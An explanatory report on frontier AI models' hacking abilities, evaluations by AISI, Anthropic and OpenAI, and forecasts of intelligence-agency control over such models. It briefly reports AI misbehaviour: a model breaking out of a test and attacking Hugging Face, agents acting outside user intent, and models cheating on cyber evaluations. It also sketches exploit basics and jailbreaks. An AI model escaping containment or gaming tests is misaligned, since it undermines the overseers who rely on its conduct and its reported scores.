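# Offensive Cyber Capability of AI Models and Intelligence-Agency Control

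## What would it mean for an intelligence agency to control an AI model?

Some general-purpose AI models can now find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Private companies build these models and sell access to them. Hacking predates AI models, and governments do much of it. Signals-intelligence agencies break into computers to collect foreign communications and data, and military cyber commands conduct operations in computer networks. Both keep their tools secret and use them under their own legal authority. Several forecasters therefore expect governments to put the most capable AI models, called frontier models, under the control of these agencies and commands. But "control" could mean anything from having a paid account to possessing the only copy.

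### From a flaw to an intrusion

Suppose a company sells a mail server program that sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the sender's name but never checks that the name fits. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, which holds the address of the next instruction. This oversight is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. While the company is unaware of the flaw, it is also a zero-day, because the company has had no days to write a patch.

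Someone finds the flaw and writes a message with a 300-byte sender's name. The last bytes of the name send the server to commands hidden in the same message. That message is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause an effect. The attacker mails it to a ministry that runs the program. The server carries out the commands, and the attacker can read the ministry's mail and look for a way into its other machines. Real systems have defenses against attacks this simple, and an attacker often has to link several vulnerabilities into an exploit chain, which is one reason this was specialist work. If the company learns of the flaw and releases a patch, the exploit stops working on servers whose owners install the patch.

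An AI model can do two of these jobs: reading the program for flaws and writing the exploit. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* (Goldstein, April 2026) relays an account of the model Claude Mythos from its developer, Anthropic. According to Anthropic, engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find flaws that, like the mail-server flaw, let a stranger run commands remotely. By the next morning they had a complete working exploit.

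An AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, given enough computing power, and can also alter it, for instance by training away its refusals to help with attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models to themselves. Customers send requests over a network, and the developer can block a request or close an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the publisher cannot recall them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

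### The agencies and the testing bodies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals-intelligence agency and also has a defensive role. The NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes the agency's field as cryptology, which covers both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and adds that it "enables computer network operations". The NSA is a combat support agency of the Department of War (a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025) and a member of the US Intelligence Community. In the mail-server case, the NSA could have reasons to want the flaw closed and reasons to want it left open.

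US Cyber Command is the military command for operations in computer networks. It defends the Pentagon's systems, supports other commanders and conducts attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, ordered its creation in 2009, and the NSA initially lent it people and equipment. Its authority comes from the part of US law that governs the armed forces and from a classified presidential memorandum of 2018.

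One officer heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The arrangement dates from 2010 and was meant to be temporary, according to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*, but Congress has barred a split until Cyber Command has the systems and tools to operate alone. General Joshua Rudd has held both posts since the Senate confirmed him in March 2026 (Reuters, *US Senate confirms National Security Agency director, ending long vacancy*). He is therefore responsible for spying, part of the nation's cyber defence and military cyber attacks. The two bodies still act under separate authorities, so an NSA contract for a model does not prove that Cyber Command uses it.

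The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security. Its stated mission is to manage and reduce risk to the country's cyber and physical infrastructure. This includes protecting the civilian government's ".gov" networks and working with private companies, the first two tasks listed in CISA's *Cybersecurity Division Mission and Vision*. CISA would want the mail-server flaw patched.

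Another civilian body, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, tests AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but left its main role largely unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also commits it to coordinating with the Intelligence Community and the Pentagon on methods and evaluations.

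That title reflects a change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was also renamed in November. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out that the order defines SI as whatever federal law already counted as AI, so the technology is the same. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" only for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities.

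Britain divides the work differently. GCHQ's *About us* describes the agency's job as providing intelligence, protecting information and informing policy. GCHQ is an intelligence agency outside the armed forces, and it houses the country's defensive cyber centre. ITPro's *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* contrasts this with CISA, which answers to a civilian department. The National Cyber Force, which carries out operations, is a partnership of the Ministry of Defence, GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service SIS. Its commander reports to both a general and the director of GCHQ. The AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of CAISI, is a civilian research organisation separate from all of these. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of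 government.

### Five levels of control

An agency's hold on a model can take five forms. Further down the table, the developer has less left to decide.

| Level | What the agency holds | What the developer keeps | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An account or a licensed copy | The weights, the safeguards, its other customers and the right to end the contract | A contract, or a statement by either side that agency staff use the model |
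| Evaluation | The chance to test the model, perhaps before release | The decision whether to release, and on what terms | A testing agreement with the agency, or a report of its results |
| Gatekeeping | Influence over the release or over who gets the model | The weights and the business, within the limits the agency sets | A release that the developer delayed, narrowed or dropped at the agency's instance |
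| Exclusive use | Use of a model, or of its unrestricted version, that others may not have | Usually the weights and the upkeep | Existing customers lose the model, or the developer may no longer offer it to them |
| Custody | The weights, and the decision on what to do with them | At most a copy of its own, with no say over the agency's | The agency can run and alter the model without the developer's consent, and the developer cannot switch it off |

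An agency can reach a higher level of control without first having the lower ones. A regulator can block a release without having used the model, and a government could buy a copy of the weights outright while the developer kept selling the same model to everyone else.

Access is the level most easily mistaken for a stronger one, especially when the model runs on a classified government network. The weights may be on government machines, but the agency still has only access if the contract forbids certain uses and the developer can withhold the next version from a customer who ignores the terms. The level depends on which party can refuse the other. Goldstein, who thinks that the leading AI companies operate beyond the authority of government, cites the legal battle between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A developer can hardly be in such a dispute unless it has kept some control of its own.

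CAISI is a government body, but its tests put the NSA at the evaluation level only if the NSA runs some of them or receives the results. This is hard for outsiders to determine because CAISI coordinates with the Intelligence Community and neither side publishes everything they share. Testing a model also doesn't imply any power over its developer. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission because the Chinese company Z.ai had released it as an open-weight model in June 2026.

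Advising on how to test models is even further from controlling them than evaluating them is. The NSA's AI Security Center, announced in 2023, was to become the focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) joined CAISI, CISA and others in issuing ten practices for "SI control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions outside their user's intent, such as breaking into a system during a test. In that phrase, "control" means a person's control over a running agent, not an institution's ownership of the model. The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but developers may decline.

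Showing that an agency acts as a model's gatekeeper requires evidence of why access was restricted. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos from general release and gave a version to a consortium of several dozen organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. According to Goldstein, the company decided who got the model. Developers use the term "trusted access" for this practice of giving a model's full cyber capability only to users they have vetted. Outsiders can't tell whether a company held back a launch on its own judgement or at an agency's request unless they have a document, a credible account from someone involved, or a rule that gives the agency a part in the decision. The obvious place to look for such a rule is the US executive order of 2 June 2026, under which a classified process sets a threshold of cyber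 capability for certain models.

Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, gave a loosely worded motive for exclusive use in 2025. He told the Senate that he wanted advantages from artificial intelligence while "denying similar advantages to adversaries", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Denying a model to adversaries is much less restrictive than also denying it to American banks and software firms. If an agency receives a version of a model without its usual refusals, it has exclusive use of that version only if no other vetted customer receives it.

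In the forecast, custody means that an agency holds the weights of a leading commercial model and others cannot use it, much as they cannot use an exploit that the agency keeps secret. This is stronger than downloading an open-weight model, which any agency can do, or training a government model, which a state could do. Neither of those takes anything away from a developer. An agency might obtain a copy of a commercial model's weights without leaving a public trace, but if a company withdrew a model already on sale, its customers would notice the same day.

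### The question, and why use is not control

The first claim is that offensive cyber capability causes governments to move up these levels. The second is that this movement ends in custody. Either claim could be true without the other.

The causal claim is hard to test because intelligence agencies would take up AI even if no model could hack. The NSA processes vast amounts of text and speech, and it announced its AI center in 2023, more than two years before Mythos. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the agency would regroup its work around five mission centers, starting in October. The planned AI center suggests that AI matters to the agency, but it does not show whether hacking ability was the reason or whether the NSA has gained any power over a company's model. Better evidence would be a government step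 that closely followed a finding about a model's cyber capability, that officials justified by that finding, and that did not apply to equally advanced models without that capability.

The claim about custody needs its own evidence, since a government could act as a gatekeeper without ever taking custody. Predicting only that the security agencies will become "more involved" is too vague, because a single contract with one of them would make the prediction correct.

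Suppose an NSA analyst asks a commercial model to examine the mail program, and the model finds the flaw and writes the exploit. The agency can keep that exploit secret indefinitely, and the developer may never learn what became of it. But the developer still controls the model. It can sell the same model to the mail company, whose engineers may find the flaw that week and patch it. It can also train the next version to refuse such requests, or retire the current one. The NSA's use of Mythos is access in this sense, however valuable the results. The agency would need a say over who else gets the model to keep the mail company from finding the flaw with it, and would need the weights to be sure of still having the model after a dispute with the developer.

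## Why do forecasters expect hacking ability to bring in the security agencies?

Before any AI model could hack like an expert, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that government would take charge of frontier AI. His book-length essay *Situational Awareness* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex intellectual work at least as well as people. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, dates the essay to 4 June 2024 and questions the assumptions behind its claim that AGI was close.

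Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*, his chapter on government. He expected officials to ignore the matter and then move very fast, as they had with Covid in March 2020. He thought a frightening demonstration would help change their minds, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons, a model that hacks critical systems on its own, or something else entirely. He also thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading American AI companies would be a major factor.

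Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the essay as a call for the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history, but Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not involve literal nationalisation. He compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, the companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The government would keep the military uses, and companies would pursue civilian ones once the danger had passed. On the five levels of control, this is exclusive use of the military capability and something close to custody, because a government chain of command would decide what happens to the weights.

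*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., April 2025), a month-by-month scenario, gives hacking a larger role. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows its new model, Agent-2, to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the US AI Safety Institute. The officials care most about cyberwarfare. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can run at once and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone mentions nationalising OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials think that would be premature. The President's advisers, who come from the technology industry, warn him that nationalisation could ruin what makes the company valuable. He adds some security requirements to the company's Pentagon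 contract but otherwise holds off.

Then Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team. By May the contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on the models. In August officials draft a plan to seize data centres from OpenBrain's weaker competitors and give them to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In October, after a leaked memo warns that the newest model may be working against its makers, the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee of officials and executives. The scenario gives three reasons for the committee: fear of the model itself, fear of a private company with too much power, and ordinary worries such as job losses. Hacking ability is not among them. So even in the scenario closest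 to the thesis, hacking ability leads to official attention and a stricter contract, but the larger changes result from other events.

The scenario is also vague about which agencies gain. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland break down the fifty officials who know what Agent-2 can do: fifteen from the White House, ten each from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and CISA, and five from the AI Safety Institute. The NSA isn't on the list, though some of the ten Pentagon officials could work there.

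### Forecasts made after Mythos

The forum post *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI* (2026), which its writer calls "amateur thoughts", ties the prediction to hacking more directly than the earlier forecasts did. It responds to a New York Times report that Mythos had prompted the White House to consider vetting models before release. The post asks what the point of government hackers would be if the companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for Mythos, now had more hacking power than the NSA. It predicts a "national security" tier for any AI above a certain level of general intelligence, and a kind of nationalisation in which the companies become partners of the government in fact if not in law. It sets no date and offers no evidence that the companies had overtaken the NSA. Such evidence would be hard to find because the agency keeps its capabilities secret.

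In *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht describes government control growing through repeated incidents rather than a single trigger. An incident alarms officials, they overreach, critics talk them part of the way back, and some of the new control remains when the next incident comes. One of his examples is an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after the model broke out of a test. He expects dangerous biological capabilities to follow hacking capabilities, and open-weight models to spread both.

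In Leicht's account, the government started with no legal authority. It told developers that it wanted a part in decisions affecting security, and they were too worried about the alternative to refuse. He expects the June executive order to make the NSA a "vital node" in AI policy, because an agency that sees models early will notice that it could also slow their release. He leaves readers to work out from the export laws and the Defense Production Act how fast a president could turn an AI company into a "locked-down quasi-governmental body". At the time of writing, he thought the United States was nearing a public-private partnership "in all but name". He doesn't welcome this, and wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators to keep a share of the power, because once the information is classified, the intelligence agencies can argue that only they are competent to judge it.

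Others expect companies to stay private. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers seizure unlikely in most democracies and expects governments to use equity stakes, procurement, export controls and national-security vetoes instead. He calls this nationalisation and says that it has already begun. His forecast is easy to fulfil, because even a small non-voting government share in a company would count. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* (March 2026).

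By October 2026 the looser forecasts fit events better than the stronger ones. The government had gained some say over releases, and an export order of 12 June had temporarily taken one Anthropic model off the market, but the companies still held their models' weights. This is weak evidence against Aschenbrenner, who came closest to predicting government custody, because his window runs to 2028. *AI 2027* doesn't predict its joint committee until October 2027, and it treats everything after 2026 as much less certain. Leicht, Kalash and the *Dawn* post predicted partnership without a deadline, but their forecasts deserve less credit for being right because they drew on the events of 2026.

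### The argument, step by step

None of these forecasters sets out the whole route from hacking ability to state control, but their texts together suggest this one:

1. A model becomes about as good at hacking as a human expert, and its owner can run many copies at once.
2. The security agencies recognise what the model is worth, because hacking is their trade.
3. They want to use it, to deny it to rivals, and to protect both American networks and the model itself.
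4. It comes to look intolerable that a private company decides who gets the model.
5. The state takes that decision away from the company.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the training that teaches their fictional Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. They expected it to score 85% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, which would match a top professional team on tasks that take such a team four hours. If they are right about the cause, a company that builds a programming assistant also builds a hacking tool. Leicht hopes that researchers can learn to separate dangerous abilities from general ones, so that nobody can easily train the dangerous ones back in. If they succeeded, developers could sell a programming assistant without the hacking ability, and the argument that this ability will bring in the security agencies would be much weaker.

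The forecasters mostly assume the second step. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon sees the value of Agent-2 at once, and the *Dawn* post relies on a rhetorical question. The assumption is reasonable, but recognising a tool's value doesn't put an agency in charge of it, and in 2026 much of the alarm came from outside the security agencies. Ball recounts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank leaders after the Mythos announcement. Leicht attributes the Treasury Secretary's involvement to small banks that feared for their security. In May the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was deciding who got access to the most powerful model and was fighting the intelligence side over who should be in charge.

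The argument depends most on the claim that private control would look intolerable. Aschenbrenner argues that nobody would let a chief executive command a nuclear arsenal, and that start-ups can neither keep out Chinese intelligence nor resist commercial pressure to cut corners on safety. But he is writing about superintelligence, which he expects to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. A model that only hacks as well as an expert would be much less powerful. Security firms already employ human experts, so a forecaster who relies on hacking alone needs to explain how many AI experts a company could control before a government objected.

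Leicht's historical argument does apply to hacking. Early nation states disarmed warlords and other private forces, and later ones absorbed each powerful new technology, from tanks to supercomputers. He expects states to do the same with AI. He concedes that governments tried and failed to restrict strong encryption in the "Crypto Wars", but he thinks they failed because encryption was by nature too hard to control. AI needs large data centres, scarce chips and heavy investment, all of which a government can reach. This is persuasive for the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a downloaded open-weight model is more like encryption. Leicht himself expects today's dangerous abilities to reach consumer hardware unless governments intervene.

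For the last step, Aschenbrenner relies on precedent, above all the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises, including the claim that advanced AI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that a state takeover follows from them. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, goes further and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The precedent is also weaker than it sounds, because even in Aschenbrenner's telling the government moved slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of delay, and the full programme began only in December 1941.

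Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, points to practical obstacles to nationalisation. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at the leading companies, and a secret government project might be unable to employ them. Taxpayers would also have to pay for data centres that cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more. He thinks models such as Mythos are both weapons and ordinary business software, and he opposes nationalisation partly because it would slow the software's spread. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted the seizure of their data centres.

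Leicht doubts that AI companies would resist government control. They need the government's goodwill, the government needs their technology, and he thinks developers who believe they are close to superintelligence may be glad to hand over some of the responsibility. This makes a mild form of the final step more likely and a severe form less likely, because a government that gets its way by asking has little reason to take on the cost of running an AI company.

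These predictions are also hard to test because publishing them may affect the outcome. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on securitisation theory, which holds that people turn an issue into a security matter partly by describing it as one. On this view, Aschenbrenner's essay may help to bring about what it predicts. Kokotajlo and Lifland deny any such intention and write that they hope their scenario does not come to pass. But officials read forecasts, and if one who has read these moves to control a model, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the model's hacking ability or the forecasts persuaded her.

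### Use, denial and protection

The third step bundles together motives that call for different amounts of control.

An agency that wants to use a model against foreign networks may need a copy on its own machines, so that the developer cannot see its targets, and a version that does not refuse the work. It can get both by contract. In *AI 2027* the Pentagon starts to buy OpenBrain's services for cyber operations and data analysis in late 2026, and the main obstacle is its own slow procurement. An agency has a reason to seek stronger control when the developer refuses to sell, or when the agency fears that it will. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, made a similar prediction in remarks reported by Futurism. He said that technology companies will bring about nationalisation if they take everyone's white-collar jobs and turn away the military. A company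 that willingly sells to the military removes the second of those causes, however good its model is at hacking.

To deny the model to rivals, the agency needs a say over who the developer's customers are, which is gatekeeping. A contract alone wouldn't stop the developer from selling the same model to rivals the next day. How strict the gatekeeping becomes depends on whom officials consider a risk, and Leicht describes how that group could grow. If a company publishes a model's weights, others can train away its refusals. If it sells access, a competitor can distil the model by training a cheaper one on its answers. If anyone can buy an account, someone may find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the refusals. The companies can reply that an attack would take time or that jailbreaks will be rare, but Leicht thinks intelligence officials will not settle for probabilities.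 If an agency responded to every such risk by excluding another group of users, it would end up with exclusive use. But that would also exclude the banks and software firms that need the model to find their own security flaws, and Leicht doesn't show that officials would go that far.

To protect the country's networks, officials need to evaluate a model early to learn what it can do, and then give defenders access to it. That access conflicts with keeping the model for the government's exclusive use. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report on AI-enabled cyber threats, lists seven priorities for policymakers, including research that favours defence, stronger government evaluation of AI's cyber capabilities, enforcement of export controls and better security at the developers. None of the seven involves the government taking over a model.

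Protecting the model from theft is the aim that leads towards the agencies taking custody of it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or other access inside them. It presents this as the reason for growing calls for government involvement, including a formal recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Aschenbrenner thinks that a private company probably cannot withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He wants the intelligence agencies to help secure the weights, with extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection of data centres. He writes that security alone is, in some sense, enough to make the government project necessary. The government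 could still help guard the weights without deciding how they are used. In *AI 2027*, government personnel work on OpenBrain's security team after the theft, but the company still decides what to train and when to release it.

The wish to use a model for break-ins depends entirely on its hacking skill, but an agency can satisfy that wish with a contract, the weakest level of control. The forecasters' best argument for custody is the fear of theft, which would apply just as well to a model that could not hack, if it were valuable enough to steal.

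## How well can today's models find and exploit vulnerabilities?

The forecasters' argument assumes a model that can hack about as well as a human expert. The evidence that today's models can do this is strong for some parts of an intrusion and almost absent for others. An intruder has to choose a target, find a flaw, write an exploit for it, move from the first machine to the ones that matter, and avoid notice throughout. Most published results concern finding flaws and writing exploits, and much of that work comes from the companies that sell the models.

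### Finding a flaw

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos that outsiders could use, in April 2026 and published a detailed account of it the same day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple set-up. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, and asked the model in about a paragraph to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote up the flaw with a demonstration exploit. To stop many copies from finding the same flaw, the researchers gave each copy a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most promising. A final copy filtered out trivial reports.

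In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let a stranger crash machines over the network. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the researchers could not have known beforehand which run would succeed. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that testers have spent years trying to crash with millions of random files. That flaw was less serious, and the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit.

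They searched for unknown flaws because Mythos had nearly reached the top score on their older tests, and because a model may solve a published problem by reproducing an answer from its training data, which can't include a flaw that nobody has reported. Most of the flaws they describe are memory errors, like the overlong sender's name in the mail-server example, partly because a standard tool can confirm such errors automatically. The account is therefore weaker evidence about other kinds of flaw, such as a mistake in the rules for who may read a file.

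Anthropic claims that the model found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Outsiders could check very little of the new claim at the time, because software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest to prevent attacks. For some of these, it published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Anyone can check the document against the hash once Anthropic releases it, but until then the hash doesn't show how serious the flaw is.

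Human experts hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculate that, if the remaining reports are as good, the model has found more than a thousand further critical flaws. But Anthropic sends reviewers the flaws that look most severe, so the 198 may not be typical.

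### Writing the exploit

Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and in March 2026 the researchers thought it was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases. Both models started from known flaws, so the test measures exploit writing separately from the search for flaws.

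The same team also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash that each model can cause. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and at tier 5 the attacker controls which instructions the program runs. The researchers gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Opus 4.6's best result was a single tier 3 crash, while Mythos reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets. Even that small share matters, because an attacker needs only one such target that the victim uses. Mythos sometimes failed, as when it found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart but could not turn it into a working exploit.

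Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has independently tested models on both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In its "capture-the-flag" tasks, a model must break into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

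OpenAI ties its own precautions to tests of these skills. At the "High" level of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the "Critical" level it needs them during development too, even if it never plans a release. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. (A hardened system is one whose makers have added defenses against attack.)
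- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when a person gives it only a general goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its coming model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, after rating all earlier models High at most. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all of them in V8, the component that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it discovered during the test. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections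 and ran commands on the host computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These results support the first condition, but OpenAI's examples cover only a few products, and the condition requires "many" systems. They provide little evidence about the second, since an exploit chain is only part of a whole attack. OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the assessment and announced the result, and an internal group of its leaders oversees the framework. The US government's threshold for covered frontier models is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Critical model would meet it.

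The Critical rating also doesn't describe what an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI obtained the published ExploitBench results using the access it gives vetted defenders, and planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first. A security agency would therefore learn little about the model's full ability from an ordinary account.

### Moving through a network

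An exploit may give an intruder only one machine, and the valuable files are often on another. AISI tests whether models can carry an attack further on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

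AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. Ten attempts are few, so part of the rise could be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

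Both ranges are easier than a real operation. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to get past the outer defenses. The networks are small, have no active defenders to notice an intruder and respond, and lack much of the defensive software that companies normally run. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can on its own attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has gained access, but that the tests cannot show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

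Other features of the tests may understate what a model can do. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Reaching the goal by a shortcut can give a model a higher score than its skill at the intended task would earn, although in a hacking test, finding an unintended way in may itself show skill.

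### Staying hidden and choosing a target

A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for a year has to go unnoticed the whole time. AISI's ranges don't measure stealth, because they don't penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. An attack that would have alerted staff at step 3 still counts as a full success if it reaches step 32. AISI planned new ranges with monitoring and real-time response. As of late November 2026, its blog listed no post on Astra's performance on any range, with or without defenses.

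Choosing a target requires knowing which ministry has the information, which of its suppliers has weaker defenses and whether the likely gain is worth the risk of discovery. In Anthropic's and AISI's tests, people chose the targets. Anthropic's model ranked files within a program that the researchers had chosen. The second condition for OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to covering this choice, because it requires the model to plan an attack from a general goal, but OpenAI has published no test of that kind for Astra.

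The missing measurements matter less to the forecasts than they might seem to, because signals-intelligence agencies already employ people who choose targets and avoid detection. Those people could use a model that only finds flaws and writes exploits. But such a model does not replace an agency. The fear raised in the *Dawn* post, that AI companies might now have more hacking power than the NSA, takes into account only part of what the NSA does.

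### Was Mythos a break with the trend?

Aschenbrenner expects some shock to prompt the government to act, and a sudden jump in models' hacking ability could be that shock. Steady improvement would give officials time to prepare.

AISI tracks the growth of models' cyber capability with a "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase the horizon almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI left open whether they were an isolated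 break or the start of a faster trend.

The exact size of the jump is unknown because the test was too easy for the models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Human testers had timed only a little over a third of all the tasks, and AISI relied on expert guesses for the rest. Still, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

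Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that there had been no sudden jump in AI capability. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole 2026) relies first on SWE-bench Verified, a test of general programming. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. However, the test does not measure hacking, and because scores cannot exceed 100%, there was little room for a jump to appear.

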